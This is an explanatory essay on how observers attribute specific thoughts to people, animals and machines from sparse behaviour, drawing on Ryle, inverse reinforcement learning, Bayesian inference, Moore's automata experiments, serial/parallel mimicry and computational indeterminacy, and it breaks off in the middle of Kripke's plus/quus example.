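# Saying What a Silent System Is Thinking: Hidden Mental Content and How Observers Fill It In

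## What it takes to say what someone is thinking

To attribute mental content is to say what a person, an animal or a machine is thinking, not just that it is thinking. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, and psychologists call the skill mindreading. Philosophers of mind ask what makes such an attribution true and how an observer could know that it is. Attribution is difficult when behaviour provides little evidence, as with a long pause, a one-word answer, or a patient who can signal only yes or no. Such behaviour often supports the generic attribution that some thinking is going on, but it gives much less support to a specific attribution, that the system is having a particular thought or working on a particular problem.

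Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), an Oxford philosopher, built much of his late work around Rodin's statue *The Thinker*, which he called by its French name, *Le Penseur*. The figure sits on a rock with his chin on his hand. He may be composing a tune, translating a poem or looking for the proof of a theorem, and the pose would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* traces Ryle's interest in the figure to a gap in his best-known book, *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The book dealt largely with thinking that shows in what people do, and left out some central cases in which there may be no performance for anyone else to witness.

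### Thin and thick description

Ryle approached the problem by distinguishing two ways of describing an action. In his example, two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. As Geertz (1973) retells it in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, a camera would record the same movement in both boys, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, using a code they share, without the others noticing. "He contracted his eyelid" is a thin description because it reports only the movement, while "He signalled to his friend" is a thick description because it includes what the boy was trying to do.

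The correct thick description can change and gain layers while the eyelid movement stays the same. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. Unsure of his mimicry, he first practises at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that did not exist, in which case the parodist is wrong about what he is making fun of.

Geertz, an anthropologist, made the phrase famous, and in doing so shifted its sense. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, compares the two men closely. In Ryle's usage a thick description is a thin one with more information added, like further layers in a sandwich, and it still describes one and the same act. In Geertz's usage the fieldworker moves among rival interpretations and never reaches a plain description underneath them. Descombes objects that an account with immunity from the facts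 has stopped being a description at all. For the question of what someone is thinking, Ryle's sense is the better starting point, because it leaves room for error: if the boy winked, an observer who reported a twitch was wrong. (The phrase has a further descendant in ethics, where, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts, Bernard Williams adapted it to cover notions such as treachery and courage. That is a different subject.)

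Ryle wrote that if Le Penseur is composing as he hums, he hums "composingly", testing his notes experimentally and suspiciously, cancelling some and rehearsing others. By chance, he might have hummed the same notes "gramophonically", with his mind on something else. So even a perfect transcript of the notes would not show whether he was composing.

The Thinker is also a harder case than the winker. An observer who sees the winker's friend grinning across the room has most of what they need to tell a wink from a twitch. But a man lost in thought has turned away from his surroundings, so an observer can learn little from them about what he is thinking.

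### One activity or two

Ryle denied that the composer differs from the idle hummer by silently doing something else as he hums. A statesman who signs a peace treaty does much more than write the seven letters of his surname, but he does not perform a second act. He ends a war by writing those letters. Descombes reports Ryle's contrasting case of a person who does two things at once, greeting his aunt while patting her dog on the head. The winker does only one thing, as does the soldier who obeys an order by lowering his arms. "Obey" can never give the thin description of what a soldier does, because no act consists only of obeying.

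Ryle sought an account of thinking between behaviourism and Cartesianism. The behaviourist reduces thinking to outward behaviour or murmuring, while the Cartesian, who holds that the mind is an immaterial thing beside the body, adds a hidden process to the murmuring. Ryle (1968), in *Thinking and Reflecting*, also complained about the fashion for identifying thinking with sequences of bits of French or English. In his view, neither the behaviourist nor the Cartesian can explain what it means to hum notes "experimentally". The word describes the purpose of the humming, not an extra ingredient: the person hums the notes *in order to* find out whether they will do.

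So the medium hardly matters. In a passage from Ryle's essay "Thinking and Self-Teaching", which the University of Virginia (2014) reproduces in a database of metaphors, Le Penseur may draw his diagrams on paper or only picture them, and may put questions to himself aloud or under his breath. What counts is what he is trying to do by these means. The observer therefore faces two separate obstacles. The murmuring may be inaudible, and hearing it does not by itself reveal what it is for. A device that played silent speech aloud would remove only the first obstacle.

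Ryle's view does not imply that any observer can tell what someone is thinking. He granted that people can keep their thinking secret by doing it in imagined words instead of spoken ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for him, sometimes only the agent can say whether she was calculating, planning or letting her mind wander, and what her musings were about. He thought this privacy harmless. It covers only some episodes, and the agent reports them afterwards in words she learned from other people, which have public standards for their use. That may well answer a philosopher who doubts whether anyone could ever know another mind, but it doesn't help an observer when the thinker cannot or does not report her thoughts.

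Ryle's own thick description of Le Penseur also doesn't specify what the man is thinking about. Ryle said that pondering is trying out tracks of one's own making to see whether they lead anywhere. This may be a good account of the kind of activity pondering is, but Ryle supplied its object, such as a melody or a theorem, by hypothesis. *If* the man is composing, then he is humming in such and such a way. Ryle thus explained what a specific attribution would amount to, but not how anyone would establish one.

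The philosopher Bernard Williams found the late essays weak on other grounds. He reviewed the posthumous collection *On Thinking* for the London Review of Books in 1979 and called the essays "mannered, empty and unconvincing", complaining mainly that they lack supporting argument. In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle had rested his claims about language on a scheme of categories. He later dropped the scheme but kept the claims, which left no explanation of why facts about English usage should be evidence about thinking. One of Williams's examples bears on the Thinker. Ryle held that it makes no sense to say that someone thinks in English, or in words at all. The only argument Williams could find for this was that a translator weighing words thinks *about* them and not *in* them, but the translator may be thinking about those words in other words.

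Ryle's defenders have answered in two ways. Palmer (1984), in *Ryle Cogitans*, suspects that Williams did not read the essays closely, and argues that Ryle was taking the puzzle back to his own philosophical roots. Tanney (2014), in *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, holds that critics mistook a set of observations for a theory. Ryle told an interviewer that he had collected a hat, a cap, a mackintosh and a scarf, but had not yet found a peg to hang them on. Tanney's defence weakens the charge that Ryle had a bad theory. It is less effective against Williams's charge that Ryle did not give reasons, because observations about thinking need reasons too.

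Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, reads Ryle as holding that an action is bodily behaviour carried out in a certain manner, which an adverb describes. But a motionless, silent thinker seems to offer no behaviour for an adverb to describe. Ryle saw the problem and proposed to count certain omissions and failures to act as part of mental life. Whether that is enough remains in dispute. Dougherty's annotated bibliography, *Gilbert Ryle*, lists a 2015 essay in which Paul Snowdon challenges the idea that the adverbial reading achieves what Ryle wanted from it. The distinction between thin and thick description does not depend on the outcome, because even someone who believes that a hidden process makes the difference between composing and idle humming needs a thick description to say which is going on.

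### Content and the levels of attribution

The content of a thought is what the thought is about and how it represents that thing. If Le Penseur thinks that the second line of the poem does not scan, his thought is about the second line and represents it as not scanning. Philosophers call a claim that can be true or false, such as the claim that the line does not scan, a proposition. They call a state of mind directed at a proposition, such as belief, desire, hope or doubt, a propositional attitude. People can have different attitudes toward the same proposition. For example, one translator may fear that the line does not scan while her rival hopes that it doesn't.

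Ryle distrusted talk of contents because it suggests that words carry something that could be taken out and inspected. He compared a word to a penny, which is more than a metal disc but isn't a disc plus a second object that can't be pocketed. We can still use the word "content" without implying that there is such an object. To give the content of a thought is to answer the question "What was she thinking?", usually with a clause that begins with "that". Not every answer takes this form. Ryle pointed out that Mozart's thinking resulted in music to be played rather than a statement.

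Thoughts also differ in how they relate to time. Jones believes that the earth is round even when he is asleep, eating or playing tennis. This is a standing belief, and it shows in an open-ended range of things he would say, infer or imagine if the occasion arose. An occurrent thought happens at a particular moment, as when it strikes Jones at ten past four that he has left the oven on. Ryle drew a related distinction, which *Ryle and thinking* (Sibley, 1970) describes as the difference between thinking in the sense of pondering or calculating and thinking that something is the case. Observers need different evidence for standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts. They can collect signs of a standing belief over years, but an occurrent thought may be gone in a second and leave no trace. The question about the Thinker concerns what is occurring in him now.

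Answers to it can be more or less specific, and it helps to separate four levels:

1. The system is thinking. (The general doubt whether others have minds at all belongs here, and to a later section.)
2. It is in a certain kind of process, such as solving a problem, remembering or daydreaming.
3. It is working on a particular problem.
4. It is having a particular thought now.

An observer can be nearly certain what kind of thinking someone is doing and still have little idea which problem she is thinking about. Suppose a woman on a train has a crossword on her knee with fourteen clues still blank. Her pen hovers over the grid and her lips move slightly. A passenger opposite can be nearly certain that she is thinking, and almost as certain that she is solving the crossword rather than daydreaming. If he puts the chance that she is solving at 95 per cent, and she is working on one blank clue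 at a time with nothing to favour any of them, his confidence that she is on 7 down should be about 7 per cent (0.95 divided by 14). Working on 7 down implies solving, and solving implies thinking, so the more specific claim can never be more probable than the one it implies.

Then she writes IRIS at 7 down, where the clue is "Flower around a pupil". The best guess now is that she was working on 7 down, though she may have been stuck on 12 across and seen the answer to 7 down in passing. We still don't know what she was thinking half a minute earlier. She could have been running through four-letter flowers, wondering about schools, or staring at the letters she already had.

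Observers do not always work out the levels of someone's thinking from the top down. If a man mutters "seventeen" during a silence, they learn part of his present thought but may not know what problem it belongs to.

### Three reasons for not being able to say

When an observer cannot settle on a specific attribution, there are three quite different things that may be wrong.

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several rival attributions, one of which may still be true. Before the woman wrote anything, the passenger could not tell whether she was thinking about 7 down or 12 across, but she may have known which clue she was on. The remedy is more or better evidence, which he could get by asking her.

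Indeterminacy means that no fact makes one of the rival attributions the true one. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the alphabet song have the same tune. Suppose that a man who learned both songs as a child hums it absently while washing up. No words are running through his head, and he is no more inclined to continue with one set of words than with the other. More evidence will not help us decide which song he is humming, because there is no fact for it to reveal. It is sensible to make the coarser claim that he is humming that tune, since that claim is true.

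Content is inexpressible when there is a fact about what it is, but no sentence in human language states it exactly. Suppose a dog sniffs a lamp post, recognises the scent, and groups it with others by a similarity that no human language has a word for. "It thinks the neighbour's terrier has been here" comes close, but relies on the concepts of neighbours and breeds, which the dog may not have. An observer could have all the evidence and still lack the words. A new term would help, or a paraphrase with a note on where it is inaccurate.

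The three can look alike to an observer, because in each case he hesitates over which sentence to use. If he mistakes indeterminacy for underdetermination, he will keep gathering data about the man at the sink, though no amount of it will settle the question. If he makes the opposite mistake, he will give up on the woman with the crossword, who could have told him what she was thinking.

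## Why the same behaviour fits many different thoughts and processes

The passenger on the train could not tell 7 down from 12 across, because the pen would have hovered in the same way over either. His difficulty is an instance of a general argument:

1. Different thoughts, and different processes, can lead to the same output.
2. An output favours one candidate over another only if it was more likely to come from that candidate.
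3. Some of the rival candidates were equally likely to produce the output that the observer saw.
4. So the output gives him no reason to prefer any one of those candidates to the others.

Few people would dispute the first step, and the second is close to a definition of evidence. An observer has to establish the third separately in each case. It is true of a grunt, which could accompany almost any thought, but much less true of a page of algebra, which few trains of thought would have produced. The conclusion does not imply that the remaining candidates are equally probable, since the observer may have had good reason to favour one before the output appeared.

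More behaviour doesn't always rule out rival explanations, although it did on the train when the woman wrote IRIS. It can leave them all as plausible as before, and sometimes the attempt to collect it destroys the evidence that would have separated them.

### Trading beliefs against desires

A woman opens the left of two cupboards. She may want biscuits and believe they are on the left. She may want tea and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the biscuits and believe they are on the right. People act on beliefs and desires together, so an observer can attribute a different desire to her and still predict the same act, as long as he changes the belief he attributes to her to match.

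Watching more acts of the same kind may not reveal which thoughts produced them. Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever the nuisance of carrying it is less than his expected loss from getting soaked, measured on the same scale. If he thinks the chance of rain is 10 per cent and rates a soaking at 20, his expected loss without an umbrella is 2. If he thinks the chance is 50 per cent and rates a soaking at 4, it is also 2. If we offered him a hundred umbrellas of different weights that morning, he would accept and refuse the same ones in both cases.

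We could distinguish the two accounts with a different choice, by offering him a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. He should pay up to 10 pence for it if the first account is right, and up to 50 pence if the second is. But this works only if an extra pound is worth as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one, which is another assumption about his desires.

### Inferring goals from actions

Computer scientists have a formal version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the computer looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the computer starts from the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function.

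Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that gives zero for everything, because under it every policy is equally good. It also includes every rescaled copy of any function that fits. This ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the agent prefers. Other ambiguities do matter. For example, a driver who goes home by the coast road every evening may enjoy the sea view or may dislike the tunnel on the inland road. Watching more of the same trips will not show which, but seeing how the driver responds to a new inland road without a tunnel might.

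The driver's case suggests that the observer needs to watch an agent in varied environments. This is largely right for an agent that always acts optimally, because watching it in enough different environments can remove every ambiguity except the harmless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without the assumption of optimality. They described an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair of planner and reward function fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

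Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy *π* whatever the rewards are. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so observing more behaviour could not settle what its goals are.

Three extreme pairs show how wide the choice is:

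- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces *π* regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for exactly what it does in each situation, and its planner takes whatever pays most at once.
- The agent gets a penalty for exactly what it does, and its planner always takes whatever pays least.

If a pair of goals and planner fits the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits. A father who loses to his daughter at chess may want to win but choose his moves badly, or want to lose and choose them well.

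Such pairs seem contrived, but choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure, the three extreme pairs are among the simplest, because a short program can build each of them from the policy itself. Reversing a pair only adds two minus signs, which barely lengthens the program, so simplicity alone cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also argued, as a conjecture, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to include the details of how people's biases work. The whole approach depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

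Yet people judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could derive them from observed behaviour alone. The assumptions can be modest. Suppose a father playing chess with his daughter explains a certain checkmate to her, then walks into it a minute later. To suspect that he lost on purpose, we need only assume that he would not overlook what he had just described. But such assumptions may be wrong. Many programs that infer people's goals assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, so systematic biases can lead the programs to infer the wrong goals.

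### Bayes' rule and the printed 7

Instead of picking one reward function, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability for each. Their method relies on Bayes' rule, which applies equally well to thoughts:

P(thought | output) = P(output | thought) × P(thought) ÷ P(output)

The prior, P(thought), is how probable the observer thinks the thought is before seeing the output. The likelihood, P(output | thought), is the probability that this thought would lead to this output. Dividing by P(output), the sum of prior times likelihood over all the candidate thoughts, makes the results add up to one. Each result is a posterior, the probability of a thought after the observer has seen the output.

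Suppose a system has the numbers 3, 4 and 5 among its inputs, and it prints "7". An observer considers four possible sources.

| Possible source | Prior | Chance of printing "7" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Recalling the number of days in a week | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Finding the next prime after 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
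| Picking a digit at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The output cuts the probability of a random pick from 10 per cent to about 1, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the other three explanations. Addition was ahead of recall by four to three before the system printed anything, and it still is. Their ranking comes wholly from the prior, so a second observer who began with 0.2 for addition and 0.4 for the prime would see the same "7" and end up with the opposite ranking.

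If the system runs again on the same inputs and prints "7" again, the probability of the random pick falls to about 0.1 per cent and those of the other three candidates hardly change. More evidence reduces the influence of priors only among candidates that give different probabilities to that evidence, so the two observers would still disagree after a thousand more sevens.

### How much a yes or a no can convey

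Information theory limits how much even a skilled observer can learn from a signal. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If a system could be having any of 1,024 equally likely thoughts, the observer starts with ten bits of uncertainty, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. A yes/no signal can remove at most one bit on average, which leaves at least nine.

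The best yes-or-no question divides the 1,024 thoughts into two groups of 512, so either answer leaves nine bits of uncertainty. Asking about one particular thought gains only about a hundredth of a bit on average. A "yes" would identify the thought, but 1,023 times out of 1,024 the answer will be "no", which leaves 1,023 candidates.

Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the thought, as in the game of twenty questions. This works only if the observer has a complete list of candidates and the thinker keeps the same thought in mind and answers every question correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer conveys at most about 0.53 bits, and the observer needs at least nineteen questions.

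A longer output can convey more information, but it may convey much less than its maximum. One of ten possible digits could carry up to 3.3 bits, but the printed "7" did not help an observer choose between addition, recall and the search for a prime.

### Experiments on a sealed box

Similar limits apply to processes, and the mathematician Edward Moore stated some of them precisely in a 1956 paper, "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines". He imagined a sealed box with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter presses buttons and watches an output, such as a lamp. Each press may move the box to another state, and the state determines what the lamp shows.

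Moore proved that no finite series of presses can identify a machine the experimenter knows nothing about, because some other machine would have responded the same way so far but would behave differently later. A lamp that has stayed dark for a thousand presses may have no power, or the box may be counting presses and will light it on press 1,001. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the related result that no algorithm can decipher every such machine when the number of states is unknown, although a large proportion of them can be deciphered.

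If the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and can reset the box between tests, he can work out how it will respond to any series of presses. But he still cannot tell whether the box contains a single state or two duplicates that respond alike, because that difference never affects the lamp.

Another of Moore's results is closer to the problem of the silent thinker. He described a box with four states and a lamp that lights only in state 4. Suppose the lamp is dark and the experimenter wants to know whether the box is in state 1, 2 or 3.

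- Button A sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and state 2 to state 1.
- Button B sends both state 1 and state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 4.

If the observer presses A first, a lit lamp rules out state 2, but the box is now in state 4 whether it began in 1 or in 3, and no later press can tell him which. If he presses B first, he loses the difference between 1 and 2 in the same way. If he had known in advance that the box was in one of two particular states, he could have told them apart. But with all three possible, no series of presses can show that the box began in state 1.

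This is a strong reason to doubt that more behaviour always helps an observer identify a thought. The passenger could have asked the woman with the crossword what she was thinking, but the question might have made her lose the thought, and her answer would then have been a reconstruction.

### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists had the same problem with human subjects. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to hold a few digits in memory and then say whether a new digit was one of them. Their response times rose almost linearly, by about 40 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. It looked as if people were checking the digits serially, one after another, because many researchers expected that extra digits would add no time if people checked them in parallel, all at once.

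*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why the straight line also fits parallel comparison. Sternberg had ruled out one large class of parallel models, in which each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it would alone, but not models in which the comparisons share a limited capacity. For example, a mind might complete 25 comparisons a second in total and divide this capacity among all the unfinished digits. It would then finish one digit every 40 milliseconds on average, however many were under way, which produces the same straight line.

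Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could mimic each other. An example with two items, A and B, shows how exact the match can be. In the parallel model, work on both starts together. A finishes at a rate of 2 per second and B at a rate of 1 per second. The times are exponential, so an unfinished item has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has already taken. The rates add up to 3 per second, so the first item finishes after 1/3 second on average, and it is A in 2/3 of cases. If A finishes first, B needs another second on average, and if B finishes first, A needs another half second.

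Now take a serial model that works on only one item at a time. It starts with A in 2/3 of cases and with B in the rest. Whichever item comes first, it works at a rate of 3 per second, so the mean is again 1/3 second. It then turns to the other item, and works at a rate of 1 if that is B and 2 if it is A. The two models agree on more than the averages. For example, the probability density for A finishing at time *t*, and B a further time *s* later, is

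parallel: 2e^(−2*t*) × e^(−(*t* + *s*)) = 2e^(−3*t*)e^(−*s*)

serial: 2/3 × 3e^(−3*t*) × e^(−*s*) = 2e^(−3*t*)e^(−*s*)

The cases in which B finishes first match in the same way. No quantity of finishing times from this task could favour either model.

The serial model does have an odd feature, which is that it works faster on an item when that item comes first. A psychologist could reject it on the ground that speed should not depend on order. That may be a good reason, but it is an assumption about minds and not something the finishing times reveal. Townsend complained that some researchers simply called such processes serial by convention, and that the convention tended to harden into an accepted fact. He was also clear that the mimicry does not make the two machines alike. One of them is working on B during the first third of a second and the other usually is not. So this is a case of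 underdetermination, not indeterminacy. (Whether the same is always true of *thoughts* is a separate question.)

### Pictures or descriptions in the head

In the 1970s psychologists were also arguing about mental images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates the experience of seeming to see something from the picture-like representations that may underlie it. Everyone in the argument accepted that people have the experience, but they disagreed about whether the mind stores the information as something like a picture or something like a set of statements.

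Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide whether mental images are represented as pictures or as propositions. A representation yields no predictions until we specify the processes that use it, so a rival theory can start from a different representation and match a successful theory's predictions by using different processes. Wherever the first theory has a process that changes one representation into another, the rival can have one that translates its own representation into the first theory's format, makes the same change, and translates the result back. This reproduces every step, and if the translation is fast enough, it reproduces the reaction times too.

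Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. On the rival theory, it holds a list of lines and angles with one number for the letter's orientation, and changes that number in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a more tilted letter. Anderson argued that small steps are no more arbitrary for a list than for a grid, in reply to the objection that the number could change in a single step.

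The recipe works only if the rival's representation keeps every distinction that the original keeps, because no process can restore information lost when the letter was first encoded. So behaviour can still refute a theory whose format discards something that people turn out to remember.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that the states of rival theories can always be translated back and forth, and he held that a difference in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had himself opposed the picture theory, also objected. In *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988), he distinguished theories that agree only on inputs and outputs from theories that also agree on how the system gets from one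 to the other. If one theory calculates a reaction time from an equation and another derives it from the number of operations performed, he thought psychologists would rightly prefer the second.

This is a good objection to a theory that adds its reaction times as an afterthought, but it is weaker against Anderson's recipe, in which the rival goes through a matching series of steps. Choosing between the two requires independent evidence about which operations are basic for the mind and how long each one takes. Pylyshyn tried to supply this evidence in his own work on functional architecture, his term for the fixed machinery on which mental processes run. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* examines the kind of evidence he thought most important, which is how much harder one task is than another.

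Anderson accepted that considerations other than behaviour might help. Direct observation of the brain could settle the issue in principle, though he thought this unlikely. Parsimony and efficiency could also help, but he found that parsimony favoured a single code for everything, while efficiency suggested three, for spatial, verbal and abstract material. He did not think that psychologists should give up theorising. Many models fail to fit the data, and proving one wrong also rules out all its equivalents.

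The argument is about the format and process of thought. Neither side doubted that the person was thinking about a letter R. Two people could have the same thought in different formats, just as a map and a list of directions can describe the same route. So uncertainty about the format, or about whether a process is serial or parallel, is not by itself a reason to doubt the content.

### What breaks a tie

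Two models that predict the same behaviour on one task may predict different behaviour on another. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel systems "shockingly hard to tell apart", but they also review experiments that distinguish them. They think earlier researchers had trouble partly because they confused the order of processing with other properties of the system, such as its capacity and when it stops.

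One successful method is to make every item on a screen a target, so that finding any one of them is enough. Extra targets don't help a serial searcher, because the first item he looks at will do. A parallel searcher usually gets faster, since he processes several items at once and can respond as soon as he identifies one. Townsend judged that the results of such experiments mostly supported parallel processing. Thornton and Gilden later extended the method and applied it to both the reaction times and the errors from 29 search studies.

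Errors made when time runs out can also help distinguish serial from parallel processing. A serial process that is cut off should leave at most one item half finished, whereas a parallel process may leave several. So if someone repeatedly mistakes two or three letters in the same display for similar-looking ones, that is evidence of parallel processing.

Experimenters can also vary timing to distinguish serial from parallel processing. Suppose five letters appear together for 200 milliseconds. Someone who reads them one at a time has about 40 milliseconds for each, and should do as well if the letters appear one after another for 40 milliseconds apiece. Someone who reads them all at once had the full 200 milliseconds for every letter, and should now do worse. Townsend reports that people did worse, as parallel reading predicts. Another method is to slow each of two operations, say one by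 50 milliseconds and the other by 30. If the operations run one after the other, the delays add up to 80 milliseconds. If they run at the same time and the person has to wait for both, the delays overlap and the total is smaller.

Each of these methods relies on assumptions and can miss some forms of mimicry, so Townsend recommends using several together. The answers may also hold only for the task tested. In one series of experiments, people seemed to compare simple patterns in parallel and switch to serial processing when the patterns became more complex.

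Intervention is often the most direct way to decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour. We can change the 4 to a 6 in the system that printed "7". If it now prints "9", as it should if it was adding, the probability of addition rises from 44 per cent to more than 99. If it prints "7" again, addition is ruled out, and recall is more likely than the next-prime rule, by about 60 per cent to 40. We can then distinguish those two by changing the 5 to a 7, because the next-prime rule would now give "11".

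These tests show what the system does with the new inputs. They are evidence about how it produced the first "7" only if it used the same process both times. That is a reasonable assumption for a machine we can reset, but much less safe for a person who had a thought once, in circumstances nobody can restore, and who may have changed her mind about the problem since.

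## Whether there is always a fact about which problem is being worked on

Anyone who could look inside a memory search as it ran would see whether it was serial or parallel. But with some devices, we can know everything about how the device works, including every voltage, and still have two descriptions of what it is doing that fit equally well.

### One gate, two functions

Engineers build computers out of logic gates, small circuits that receive voltages and produce another voltage. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Every voltage in it is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are.

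| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high stands for "true" | If low stands for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| Low | High | Low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| High | Low | Low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| High | High | High | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A logic gate that outputs high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for "true". If low stands for "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two the gate computes.

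Both readings are useful. Suppose an engineer fits the gate to a factory press that must run only while the operator has a hand on each of two buttons. Pressing a button sends a high voltage, and a high output runs the press, so the gate acts as an AND. A second engineer fits an identical gate to a fire alarm with two smoke detectors. Smoke makes a detector's voltage drop, and a low output rings the bell. Smoke at either detector is enough, so the gate acts as an OR.

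Arithmetic has similar pairs. Suppose a device adds any two numbers correctly, so it takes in 2 and 3 and gives 5. If we let each number *n* stand for 2 to the power *n*, the same run takes in 4 and 8 and gives 32, and the device multiplies. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, point out that slide rules use this. The user adds two lengths and reads the total as a product from the markings on the scales.

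Some devices have no such double. A NOT gate, which turns true into false and false into true, is still a NOT gate after we swap the labels. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, count twelve gates with a double among the sixteen possible two-input gates. If the swap leaves every part of a circuit unchanged, it leaves the whole circuit unchanged too. So anyone who claims that a system's computation is indeterminate has to show it for that system.

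### Grouping the states and saying what they stand for

Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that philosophers had confused two questions. Functional indeterminacy, as they call it, is about which physical states to count as the same. Interpretative indeterminacy is about what the states stand for. The AND/OR gate is a case of interpretative indeterminacy, since both readings sort the voltages into the same two groups.

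To illustrate functional indeterminacy, they describe a device with three voltage ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. Suppose both inputs are at 8 volts, so the output is about 5. An engineer who counts only the high range as true sees two trues produce a false. If she tries the other combinations, she will find that the device computes exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Her colleague, who counts the middle range as true as well, sees two trues produce a true and finds that the device computes ordinary OR. The two engineers agree that higher voltages mean true, and disagree only about where to draw the line. Swapping true and false would turn the colleague's OR into AND, but not into exclusive OR.

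A neuroscientist would face both questions. Even if she had recorded how fast every cell in some region fires, she would still have to decide whether 40 and 45 firings a second count as the same state, and then what that state represents.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if an observer may group states in any way, the observer can find almost any computation in almost any object, including the wall of a room. David Chalmers and others replied that a grouping must match the object's causal structure, including what the object would have done with different inputs. This requirement excludes the wall but allows both descriptions of the three-range device, because each is correct for every possible input.

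### Chess or war

Nobody supposes that a gate thinks about anything, but Fodor (1978), in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*, raised the same difficulty for whole programs. Following a suggestion by the philosopher of mind Georges Rey, he asked readers to consider one computer that simulates the Six-Day War of 1967 and another that simulates a game of chess. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, quotes Fodor's condition that the two computers match "step by step" in their "internal career".

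Dennett (1991) recalls in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Fodor's target was artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is, roughly, the theory that a word's meaning is the procedure a computer carries out in response to it. If one procedure would serve equally well for knights and for tanks, it can't be what makes a word mean "knight". Fodor thought something else does, namely how the machine's symbols are related to the world.

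A full pair of programs for chess and the war would be hard to write, but there is a small pair that anyone can check. In one game, two players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Now arrange the numbers in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other three of these numbers do, so the number game has exactly the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Suppose a sealed machine's opponent holds 2 and 5, and the machine takes 8. We can describe this move as stopping the opponent from reaching 15 or as blocking a diagonal. If the machine chooses its moves by consulting a stored list of the eight winning triples, nothing inside it makes one description more accurate than the other.

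Rapaport leaves open whether two such programs contain one algorithm or two, but explains that the answer depends on whether we count the purpose as part of the algorithm. If we do, "To win at chess, do P" and "To win the battle, do P" are different algorithms, even though both contain the same procedure, "Do P". He mentions a real example, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

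### Plus and quus

A person, unlike the sealed machine, can tell us which game she is playing. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument that this does not settle the matter, because the same doubt arises about what she means by her words. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

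*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past answers cannot show that you meant plus.

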